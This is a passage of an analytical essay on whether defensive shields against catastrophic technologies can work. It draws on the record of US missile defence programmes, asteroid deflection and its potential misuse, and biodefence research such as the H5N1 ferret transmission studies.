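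At first the attacker has ten missiles and the defender has 40 interceptors, so fewer than one missile gets through on average. The attacker then spends $4 billion on a hundred more missiles. The defender would have to spend $20 billion to keep the share that gets through at one in sixteen, and even then about seven missiles would get through because the attack is larger. If the defender can spend only $4 billion, it can buy 80 more interceptors, for a total of 120 against 110 missiles, and about 52 missiles get through. Decoys make the cost ratio far worse, since a perfect decoy that costs $1 million also draws $200 million of interceptors.

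In the 1960s Glenn Kent, an American general, studied every kind of programme for limiting the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. According to *Thinking About America's Defense*, he concluded that the Soviets could overwhelm any such programme with a larger attack, for less than the programme cost. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied in the 1980s that technology and costs change, and that the cost ratio of defence to attack was no longer a sound reason to oppose Reagan's strategic defence programme.

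Launching satellites like these has become about 90% cheaper since the early 2000s, according to *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025). But the interceptors remain expensive, and the defender needs a great many because most of them are on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a layer of 7,800 space-based interceptors would cost $743 billion over twenty years, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The layer could engage ten long-range missiles at once, so it would cost about $74 billion per missile, far more than any missile costs. This is an average, but the marginal cost is probably close to it because the number of interceptors needed grows with the number of missiles in a salvo.

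General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejected the estimate, saying "They're not estimating what we're building" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*). Defense One (2026) reported that he has also told Congress the programme will not produce interceptors of this type if it can't do so affordably. Affordability is a weaker test than Nitze's, since a rich country can afford a defence that its enemies can defeat for much less.

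Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, disliked the cost criterion because a new defence needs radars and satellites before its first interceptor is useful. He feared that opponents would include these fixed costs in the comparison and use it to reject any deployment. Tobey and Steiner thought he had "a limited but legitimate point", but they wanted to keep the criterion because dropping it would invite accusations that the programme encouraged the Soviets to build more missiles.

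A shield can work despite an unfavourable cost ratio. A government may be willing to spend five dollars for each dollar that a small terrorist group spends, because the group will run out of money first. Replicators remove this advantage because the attacker pays only for the first one and the rest build themselves. If the defender has to buy each counter-machine, the ratio worsens each time the replicators double.

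### What one leak does

A nuclear warhead that gets through can destroy a city, but it doesn't produce more warheads. If 62 of a thousand get through, the result is a catastrophe larger than any country has known, but hundreds of other targets survive. Halving the number that get through roughly halves the number of places destroyed. Improving a missile shield can therefore be worthwhile however good or bad it already is.

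An outbreak of a contagious disease dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so a defence can end it without preventing every infection. If the average is above one, a few cases can grow into an epidemic. Several imperfect measures together may therefore be enough to end an outbreak, while a slightly less effective set only slows it down.

A missile shield that stopped 99.9% of warheads would be a great success, but a free-living replicator may regrow from a single survivor. At the growth rate Freitas assumed, destroying 99.9% of the replicators sets their growth back by only about 17 minutes, and destroying all but one in a million sets it back by about 33.

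The result is different if the defenders stay in place. Suppose they destroy a replicator with probability u before it can copy itself, and that otherwise it becomes two. If u is at least one half, the descendants of any survivor eventually die out. If u is smaller, the descendants of a single survivor die out with probability u/(1−u). For u = 0.4, that probability is two in three, but with ten survivors it falls below 2%, because all ten lines have to die out. A permanent patrol can therefore tolerate survivors as long as u stays above a threshold, much as in controlling a disease. But it has to reach every place where replicators can feed, since u is zero wherever no defender goes, such as unpatrolled deep soil.

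Leakage is therefore a decisive objection to a one-time clean-up of replicators, to a patrol with gaps, and to relying on a defence that leaves a disease above its threshold when that disease could kill nearly everyone. It is not decisive against a missile shield unless someone has promised that no warhead will get through. Joy was right to demand a near-perfect shield against some replicators, but Clarke's figure of a few percent cannot show that every kind of shield would fall short of the standard it needs to meet.

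### Is partial protection worth having?

The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* argued, against some critics who treat any leaky shield as worthless, that Reagan's programme did not need to be "leakproof" because its purpose was deterrence. An enemy who cannot tell which warheads will get through cannot count on destroying a particular set of targets, and may decide not to attack. This is a good argument about a government with definite military aims, but a weak one about someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, and it does not apply to laboratory accidents, which cannot be deterred.

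A partial shield can also suit a smaller task, since a shield that a thousand warheads would overwhelm might still stop three. Trump promised that Golden Dome would be "very close to 100 percent" effective, according to *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (Harrison, 2025). By October 2026 the Arms Control Association was describing the system's purpose as defence against rogue attacks and "decapitation", a strike on the national leadership.

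Partial protection has some value even when a single failure would end humanity. If someone released a world-ending replicator once every ten years on average, humanity could expect to last about ten years without a shield. A shield that stopped 90% of the releases would extend this to about a hundred years and raise the chance of surviving a century from almost zero to about 37%. That would still be dangerous, but people could use the extra decades to improve the shield or stop the releases.

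A partial shield is not always worth having. In the missile race example, ten missiles would have hit their targets if the defender had built nothing. If the attacker built the other hundred in response to the shield, the defender spent $6 billion and took about 52 hits. Reagan's staff wanted a defence that was cheap at the margin so that the Soviets would have no reason to respond this way.

People can undo a shield's benefit themselves if they trust it and neglect prevention. A shield that stops 90% of attacks leaves them worse off than before if attacks become more than ten times as frequent.

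## The record of missile shields

The United States has worked on defences against ballistic missiles since 1957. The effort has cost more than $400 billion in 2020 prices, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), and no system has yet proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. Joy mentioned only one of these programmes. The others are a better test of his first premise, because engineers built and tested some of them.

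A long-range missile's flight has three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space, for 20 to 30 minutes if it is travelling from North Korea to the United States. In the terminal phase, it falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. A defence can attack in any phase, and each presents a different difficulty.

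### Safeguard

President Nixon announced Safeguard in 1969. Earlier plans were meant to protect cities, but Safeguard was meant mainly to protect American missile silos from a Soviet surprise attack. It had two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would destroy warheads in space, and the smaller, faster Sprint would destroy any that got through, in the atmosphere seconds before they landed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and a later protocol limited each superpower to one site with 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States defended a missile base near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

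Safeguard cost about $6 billion at the prices of the time. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day. The army shut the site within months because money was short and the system seemed unlikely to work, according to *US ballistic missile defenses 2019*.

A hundred interceptors could not have stopped an attack by thousands of Soviet warheads, and their own nuclear explosions might have blinded the defence's radars. The American Physical Society estimates that a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide. Radars have trouble tracking anything inside or behind such a cloud. Spartan's warhead was several times as powerful, so the first successful interception might have hidden the next Soviet warhead from radar. Today's interceptors avoid this problem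 by colliding with their targets, but an attacker can still create such a cloud by exploding a nuclear warhead in space.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". According to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, the plan was to attack missiles in every phase of flight, with beam weapons as well as rockets. The boost phase mattered most because one large Soviet missile could carry ten warheads and many decoys, and a hit before it released them would stop them all.

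Stein and colleagues trace the idea of putting interceptors in orbit to a 1961 air force project called BAMBI. A newer idea was to use lasers and particle beams, which would reach a missile almost instantly. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, published a study of these weapons. It found that most of the crucial components had to improve many times over, often by a factor of a hundred or more, and that they all had to improve together. It thought that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to find out whether such weapons could work and survive an attack.

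If anything, the panel was too hopeful. By the society's figures, a laser would need about three megawatts to disable a liquid-fuelled missile 600 kilometres away. HELIOS, a laser on some navy destroyers, has 60 kilowatts, a fiftieth of that. It can destroy only soft targets at short range, such as rubber dinghies.

The goal shrank as the difficulties became clear. By 1987 the Pentagon was planning a first stage that would stop only part of a Soviet first strike, enough to make the outcome uncertain. It then turned from beam weapons to small orbiting rockets called Brilliant Pebbles. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush reduced the aim to stopping attacks of up to 200 warheads. The Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993. By then the United States had spent about $30 billion on it without building a shield.

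### Why orbiting interceptors are mostly in the wrong place

An interceptor in orbit has little time to reach its target. The American Physical Society modelled an attack with the Hwasong-15, a North Korean missile whose liquid-fuelled engines burn for 289 seconds. It would take 45 seconds to detect the launch with confidence and another 20 to calculate where to aim. An interceptor fired then would have 220 seconds to reach the missile, so it would have to be within about 1,000 kilometres.

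A circle with that radius covers about 0.6% of the Earth's surface. A satellite in low orbit can't stay above North Korea, because it circles the planet in about an hour and a half while the Earth turns beneath it. If interceptors were spaced evenly around the world, only about one in 160 would be in range at any moment. The society estimates that defending against a single missile would take 400 or more interceptors, because the circles overlap and at least one interceptor must always be in range.

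Launching ten missiles together makes this ten times worse, because new interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into position, and by then the missiles' engines have nearly finished burning.

Solid-fuelled missiles are harder still to intercept. The Hwasong-18, which North Korea first tested in 2023, burns for only about 170 seconds, so an interceptor would have 120 seconds to reach it instead of 220. Because the interceptor also takes time to get up to speed, this roughly halves the distance it can cover, and the defender needs four times as many interceptors.

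| North Korean attack | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuelled missiles at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuelled missiles at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures and that the United States leaves Alaska and many of its northern cities undefended. Thirty seconds is also very little time to decide whether a launch is an attack, a different kind of missile or a trick. The defender would need 20,000 more interceptors to allow those 30 seconds against ten solid-fuelled missiles.

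Interceptors could be carried by ships and drones near North Korea instead of being placed in orbit. But the ships and drones would have to stay 100 to 200 kilometres offshore to be safe from the country's air and sea defences, and their interceptors would be chasing a missile already flying away from them over China. For a Hwasong-18 launched towards Boston from the north of the country, the society found no safe position from which even a very fast interceptor could reach it in time.

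### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system that now defends the United States mainland against intercontinental missiles, which it attacks in the midcourse phase. Its goal, which Congress set in 1999, is limited to stopping a small attack by a country such as North Korea, or an accidental launch. In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to have a first version ready by 2004, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The system has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" about 1.4 metres long, which steers itself into the path of the warhead. The American Physical Society expects the whole system to cost about $90 billion.

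Midcourse interceptors have much more time than boost-phase ones, but they have to tell the warhead from everything that travels with it. On Earth this would be easy, because air slows a moving object at a rate of

a = ρCAv² / 2m

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the object's speed, A is the area it presents to the air, m is its mass and C is a number that depends on its shape. A balloon the size and shape of a warhead but with a thousandth of its mass would slow down a thousand times as quickly. In space ρ is practically zero, so the mass makes no difference. A balloon and a warhead that leave the missile at the same velocity follow the same path, and so do spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation. The atmosphere separates the light objects from the warhead only in the last ten seconds or so of flight, too late for any interceptor that isn't already close to the target.

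Radars can look for small differences in how the objects move and reflect signals, but an attacker can vary the shapes and coatings to confuse the radars. The kill vehicle's sensor sees the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

#### What the tests measure

The society counts 11 tests since 1999, out of 20, in which the interceptors destroyed their targets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts eight failures in 19 tests, or 11 successes. If its count leaves out the hit Janes reported in December 2023, the updated total would be 12 successes in 20 tests. The success rate is between 55% and 60% on any of these counts.

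Twenty tests are too few to establish the hit rate precisely. Even if they were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for 11 hits in 20 tests would be about 32% to 77%. With four independent interceptors per warhead, about 22% of warheads would get through at the low end of that range and 0.3% at the high end.

The tests aren't a fair sample either, because the people who ran them arranged the conditions for success. Only two used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When the testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. The Pentagon plans to fire four or five interceptors at each missile in a real attack, but it has fired two at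 one target only once. It has never tested the system against several missiles at once.

Political pressure explains part of this record. To meet Bush's deadline, the Pentagon exempted the programme from its usual "fly before you buy" rule and installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed a single interception test. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million and a failure is embarrassing, so the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, has reasons to hold few tests and keep them easy. The navy, by contrast, test-fires its Trident nuclear missile about five times a year.

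The Missile Defense Agency disputed the American Physical Society's conclusions when an earlier version of the society's report appeared, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office says the system, with all its planned sensors, has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The society also accepts that the system might stop one or a few such missiles.

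The two sides differ mostly about how simple a North Korean attack would be. North Korea has tested what it said were multiple warheads and a decoy, though the test probably failed. It may now be able to launch ten or more missiles in quick succession. If the defender fires four interceptors at each suspicious object, 44 interceptors can cover only 11 objects, decoys included.

Each replacement interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which would help with this shortage. Lockheed Martin won a $17 billion contract in 2024 to develop 20 of the interceptors, or $850 million each including development. CSIS reports that the agency originally wanted them in service by 2028 but now hopes for a first flight test in 2029.

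### Golden Dome

Golden Dome revived something close to Reagan's original goal. In May 2025 Trump spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat to the United States (Moric, *Dome of Delusion*, 2025). He put the cost at $175 billion and said he expected the system to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029 (Associated Press, *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). The Pentagon's estimate has since risen to $185 billion.

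In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Just over $1 trillion of this would be for acquisition, and space-based interceptors would make up about 70% of the acquisition cost. The office's figure of 7,800 interceptors is between the American Physical Society's figures for stopping ten liquid-fuelled missiles and ten solid-fuelled ones.

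The interceptors must orbit low, at 300 to 500 kilometres, to be close enough to their targets. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains that the thin air at that height drags them down, so they last about five years. Over 20 years the government would have to buy the whole constellation about four times. At the assumed price of $22 million each, 31,000 satellites would cost about $690 billion.

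The Pentagon's $185 billion estimate runs only through 2035, according to Power 107's *CBO says Pentagon’s Golden Dome estimate off by $1 trillion*, which explains part of the difference. But the first 7,800 satellites would cost $172 billion, leaving almost nothing for radars and ground-based interceptors. The Pentagon must be planning a much smaller space layer, expecting far cheaper satellites or counting some of the costs elsewhere. It has not published the design, so the Congressional Budget Office had to work from the wording of Trump's order. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the office did not know what Golden Dome would cost "and to their credit, they say so". Defense One reported that the office's estimate falls to $448 billion without the space-based interceptors.

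The budget office designed the $1.2 trillion system to counter a full attack by a country like North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, but warned that a full-scale attack by a larger country would probably overwhelm it, according to WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects*. Its design goal is close to the one George H. W. Bush set in 1991.

Congress has also begun to resist the cost. The Pentagon requested $17.5 billion for the programme, according to Responsible Statecraft's *CBO*. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee slashed the request in a draft bill (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee said that relying on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, "threatens" the programme's success.

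### Defences that have worked at shorter range

Israel's Iron Dome has a much easier job than a shield against nuclear missiles. It shoots down rockets that fly up to about 70 kilometres, travel at about one kilometre per second and carry the equivalent of about 10 kilograms of TNT. According to the American Physical Society, it reportedly intercepts 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages, or 40% to 45% of all those launched at the area it defends. The second figure is lower largely because Iron Dome saves interceptors by not firing at rockets heading for open ground. A defence against nuclear warheads is less able to do this, since a warhead can miss a city centre by several kilometres and still destroy much of the city.

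Longer-range defences have a mixed history. In the 1991 Gulf War the American Patriot system seemed to destroy Iraqi Scud missiles over Israel and Saudi Arabia, but congressional investigators later found little evidence that it had hit more than a few. In 2017 a Patriot battery fired five interceptors at a missile from Yemen, but the warhead flew past them and exploded at Riyadh's airport.

Iran's attacks on Israel have been a much larger test. On 13 April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, after giving advance warning. Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99% of them. That figure combined slow drones with ballistic missiles, which are far harder to hit. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far away to be counted as hits.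 The society concludes from this that the defences intercepted 60% to 80% of the ballistic missiles that reached them.

Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October 2024, and satellite photographs later showed about 30 impacts at a single Israeli air base, Nevatim. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550, and Israel's defence ministry reported intercepting 86% of them. Iran attacked again in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in 2026 that all these attacks "were defeated". The defences saved many lives, but Collins used the same word for attacks in which a few missiles hit and attacks in which dozens did. The interception rates also come mostly from the governments that operate the defences, and the independent estimate for Iran's April 2024 attack was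 well below the official one.

These battles used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. THAAD, an American system, destroys shorter-range missiles near the top of the atmosphere. According to press reports, American forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors in the June 2025 war. Lockheed Martin had built at least 632 by then, so the war may have used up to a quarter of all those ever made. The Pentagon was receiving only about a dozen new ones a year, so replacing those fired would have taken roughly a decade at that pace.

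Iranian missiles are also easier targets than intercontinental ones. They travelled at about three kilometres per second, whereas an intercontinental warhead travels at more than seven. Several of the defending systems work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind the warheads. For these reasons, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects these successes as evidence that Golden Dome will work. The most important difference is the damage done by the missiles that get through. A country can carry on fighting if 20% to 40% of conventional missiles get through, but the same share of ten nuclear missiles could destroy two to four cities.

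### The case for a limited shield

Many supporters of missile defence don't promise complete protection. The Biden administration said in its 2022 missile defence review that Ground-based Midcourse Defense was "neither intended nor capable of defeating" Russian and Chinese missiles, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*. The administration said the system could still reassure allies that North Korea would not be able to blackmail the United States, prevent a small attack meant to frighten the country into giving way, make any attacker less sure of success, and reduce deaths if deterrence failed.

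The risk of an accidental launch may be the best argument for a small shield. Deterrence can't stop an accident, which would probably involve only one missile or a few, and nobody would have timed the launch to overwhelm the defence. But a Russian or Chinese missile would carry whatever decoys its owners had fitted, and American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that both countries had developed many countermeasures. A shield that works only against simple decoys might fail to stop such a missile.

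Some supporters want to go further. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, criticises the Obama administration for limiting missile defence in the belief that Russia and China would become more cooperative. The Atlantic Council expects North Korea's growing arsenal to increase the number of American interceptors. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) suggests that the commercial space industry may have made space-based interceptors practical.

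Interceptors in orbit would cost far less if they could be built and launched at the price SpaceX planned for its Starlink communication satellites, about $3 million per tonne. The American Physical Society assumes that each interceptor, with the housing that keeps it running in orbit, weighs about 600 kilograms, so the 5,500 needed against ten liquid-fuelled missiles would weigh 3,300 tonnes. Building and launching them would cost $100 billion to $180 billion at the prices the National Academies used in 2012, but only about $10 billion at SpaceX's planned price. The 36,000 needed against ten solid-fuelled missiles would cost about $65 billion at SpaceX's price.

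The United States could afford $10 billion even if it had to replace the satellites every five years. But it would still spend about $1 billion for each attacking missile, while the society estimates that one more missile would cost about $20 million. The cost-exchange ratio is therefore about 50, far above the Nitze limit of 1, and China could defeat such a shield by building more missiles. No Pentagon programme has yet achieved prices like Starlink's, and an interceptor has to be more reliable than a communication satellite because the defence may get only one chance to use it.

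### How far the missile record applies to other shields

Joy's missile example has held up well. Forty-three years after Reagan's speech, the United States still can't stop a large nuclear attack. Clarke's distinction between local defences and a national umbrella also fits the later record, though he overestimated the local defences, which have let through more than a few percent of Iran's ballistic missiles.

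Some of the reasons would apply to almost any shield. A shield's builders usually run its tests, and they have the most to lose from a realistic one. A stockpile that looks large in peacetime can run low within two weeks of fighting. The most persistent technical problem is telling a warhead from a decoy balloon. An active shield would have a similar problem recognising replicators, and would have to do it in every forest and field at once.

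Missile defence differs in other ways from defence against other dangerous technologies. Missiles are few, and the defender knows roughly how many each country has. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute. Nobody would see a terrorist release a virus, and doctors might not recognise the outbreak for weeks. In this respect, a shield against a virus is harder to build than one against missiles. But a virus takes weeks or months to spread, so the defenders don't have to succeed within four minutes. They can identify the disease, watch which measures work and try again. Fast replicators would allow much less time for this.

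Missiles also belong to states, which can be deterred by threats to their governments and cities. The United States relies on deterrence against Russian and Chinese missiles and builds its shield for smaller dangers. Deterrence can't back up a defence against a suicidal group or a laboratory accident, so that defence might have to meet a higher standard.

The enemy's ability to adapt, however, makes missile defence harder than defence against some other dangers. Much of the failure of missile shields comes from the decades and large budgets that Russia and China have spent on defeating American defences. When a germ escapes from a laboratory by accident, nobody is working to get it past the defence, although it may still evolve. A terrorist group could look for a way around a vaccine, but it can't spend as much as a nuclear power. The missile record is therefore most relevant to shields against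 rival states and least relevant to shields against accidents.

An interceptor also has to find a missile moving at several kilometres per second, tell it from decoys at a distance, and hit it. A respirator or a vaccine doesn't have to chase the virus, because it is already where the person is. Hardened buildings are the equivalent in missile defence. In April 2024, about ten Iranian warheads got past the interceptors and hit their targets, but they did little damage, largely because air bases are hard to destroy.

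## When a shield is also a weapon or a provocation

Unlike a respirator, an interceptor might threaten someone. Joy's third premise, that developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats, combines three claims. People might use the finished shield to attack. Researchers might create the danger while working out how to stop it. A shield might frighten a rival into doing something dangerous, even if its owner never misuses it. Each claim is true of some shields, but few shields are as dangerous as Joy feared.

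### Interceptors that can hit satellites

An interceptor that can hit a missile can often hit a satellite too. The satellite is the easier target, because it follows a predictable path for years and the attacker can choose when to strike. In February 2008 an American warship used a modified SM-3, an interceptor built for missile defence, to destroy a failing spy satellite about 250 kilometres up.

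A country with thousands of interceptors in orbit could also shoot down another country's rockets as they climbed. Drexler pointed out in *Engines of Creation* that such a country could blockade space and keep a rival from ever building its own shield.

The interceptors would still be less dangerous than the missiles they are meant to stop, because they are too small and fragile to fall through the atmosphere and destroy a city. They could do more harm indirectly, by destroying satellites that armies use to detect missile launches and send orders. A government that suddenly lost its satellites might assume that a nuclear attack had begun.

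### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Joy quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) on civilisations that survive by limiting what they do with technology. The same book contains a better example for Joy's third premise than any he gave. Sagan and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also described the example in a magazine article, *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994).

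Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe, about 1.5 kilometres wide, hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, so the chance in any one century is about 1 in 5,000. Governments could deflect such an asteroid with a series of nuclear explosions beside it. But they could also use the same equipment to push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

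The survey that defenders need to find dangerous asteroids would also help an attacker find one to steer into the Earth. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre across that crossed the Earth's orbit, and only about one a century would pass close enough for anyone to do this. Steering one candidate, 1991 OA, would take explosions totalling about 60 megatons before it came near in 2070. But there were probably about 2,000 such asteroids in all, and once astronomers had found them, an attacker could expect a suitable one about every five years.

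If deflection prevented every natural impact, it would remove a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. If having the equipment raised the chance of a deliberate impact by more than that, people would be safer without it. Sagan thought misuse was almost certainly more likely than a natural impact, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*. He and Ostro cited Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people would need to survive.

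They recommended that governments pay for the survey, which would cost about $300 million, but put off developing a way to deflect asteroids until astronomers found one on a collision course with Earth. With decades of warning, waiting would add almost no risk.

#### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues that Sagan overstated the danger. It points out that an asteroid would take months or longer to arrive, that everyone could watch it coming and that the defenders could push it away again. The attacker could use it only once, and a large asteroid would devastate the attacker's own country. Anyone able to move an asteroid could make biological or nuclear weapons more cheaply. The paper also quotes the RAND study *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, which concluded that asteroid weapons might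 be "of only academic interest" to countries with nuclear arsenals.

These are good reasons for a government not to want such a weapon. They would not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone, but such a person would need a space programme. The remaining danger is a ruler like Hitler in 1945, who has the resources of a state and no longer cares whether it survives.

Founders Pledge adds that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is harder than deflecting one, because a defender can send it anywhere else. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024) shows how precise an attacker would have to be. Apophis is about 340 metres wide and will pass close to the Earth in 2029. Making it hit would take a push of at least 5 centimetres per second, and a push that small would work only at a particular time and in a particular direction. Pushes of 10 centimetres to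 1 metre per second in random directions would cause a collision only about 5% of the time. A competent attacker would choose the direction, so the 5% doesn't measure an attack's chance of success.

#### What DART changed

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (2023) describes this as the first full-scale test of deflection by collision. The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by nearly 3 millimetres per second and shortened each orbit by about half an hour.

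DART showed that defenders can move a small asteroid without nuclear weapons. Sagan and Ostro had set collisions aside as too weak or too far in the future, although they thought their argument applied to any method of deflection. A spacecraft like DART would make a very poor weapon. Apophis is much heavier than Dimorphos, the asteroid DART hit, and by a rough calculation it would take a few hundred DART-sized impacts to give Apophis even the minimum push of 5 centimetres per second.

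The effect on the pair's path around the Sun was smaller still. Rahil Makadia, who led the study that measured it, put the change at 11.7 microns per second (quoted in KQ2). That would move the asteroids by only about ten kilometres in ten years, whereas the Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide.

The direction of the push is also hard to control, because a collision throws out rock and the recoil pushes the asteroid too. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) found that 96% of the boulders' momentum went south, which probably tilted Dimorphos's orbit. The European spacecraft Hera has since found that the impact flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid (Lea, 2026, *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid*). A defender can tolerate some sideways motion, but it could make an attacker miss.

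The advice to wait has held up well for large asteroids. Astronomers have found most of them, and no known asteroid threatens the Earth for at least a century. Smaller ones may arrive with much less warning. *Planetary Defence* describes a 2021 exercise in which astronomers discovered a fictional asteroid, probably 160 metres wide, six months before impact. The space agencies' planning group concluded that no spacecraft could launch in time. An asteroid that size might kill hundreds of thousands of people but would not end civilisation. Keeping a DART-like spacecraft ready for such cases makes sense, since it would add very little to anyone's ability to attack.

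Comets are the hardest case. Some arrive from beyond the outermost planet with only a few months' warning, so a defence would have to be ready before they were detected. Sagan and Ostro thought a system powerful enough to stop them was unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks.

They also doubted that countries would share what they knew about asteroids. Since then, American, European, Chinese and Russian institutions have joined a warning network whose members must report any threat they find. This makes it harder to move an asteroid secretly. But no international body has the authority to order a deflection. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) warns that if the equipment broke down during a deflection, the asteroid might come back and hit the Earth years later.

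### Research that creates the threat

Joy used to give people a joke homework assignment: use nanotechnology to create a vampire and, for extra credit, an antidote. Biodefence researchers sometimes have to work in the same order. They need a dangerous germ to test a vaccine against it, and a few of them make germs more dangerous to find out what nature might produce.

The best-known case concerns H5N1, a bird influenza virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam announced that it had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The United States government had helped pay for the work. In December its biosecurity advisers asked the journal *Science* to leave out the details, but most of them changed their minds after seeing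 a revised paper, which *Science* published in June 2012.

Supporters of the work argue that H5N1 already mutates in millions of birds, where there are no safety precautions. Some virologists had doubted that the virus could ever spread easily between mammals, and the experiment showed that it could. Health officials can look for the mutations found in the experiment in wild viruses and prepare vaccines before a pandemic starts.

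The benefit depends on how quickly laboratories analyse viruses from sick birds and people. A list of mutations can also give false reassurance, because other mutations may have the same effect.

Estimates of the risk differ enormously. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two American public health researchers, multiplied the chance that an accident would start a pandemic by the number of people it might kill. They estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause, on average, between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that with his laboratory's precautions, such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Nobody can know a laboratory's reliability that precisely, and his figure doesn't cover theft or other people repeating the work in a less safe laboratory.

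An insider at a biodefence laboratory could also release a germ on purpose. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's main biodefence laboratory. It traced the spores to a flask of anthrax that the laboratory used to test vaccines on animals. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

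Joy's third premise is therefore plausible for some biodefence research, but not for all of it. Designing a better respirator or cleaning the air in a building doesn't require enhancing a virus, and most vaccine research uses strains that already exist. A government can forbid the most dangerous experiments and still develop most biodefences.

Clarke's prediction about missile defence has not come true so far. Four decades of research have produced no weapon that makes ballistic missiles look primitive, although he was writing about the next century.

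### Why a rival may fear a shield

Nuclear powers try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if enough of their weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets, so a rival's shield that could stop those weapons would weaken deterrence.

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and A has a shield that can stop 100. If B launches all its warheads, 900 get through and the shield makes little difference. But if A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's warheads before B can launch them, the shield can stop the remaining 100. A partial shield is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first.

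B has reason to worry even if A wants the shield only for protection. B can respond by building more warheads, or by preparing to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

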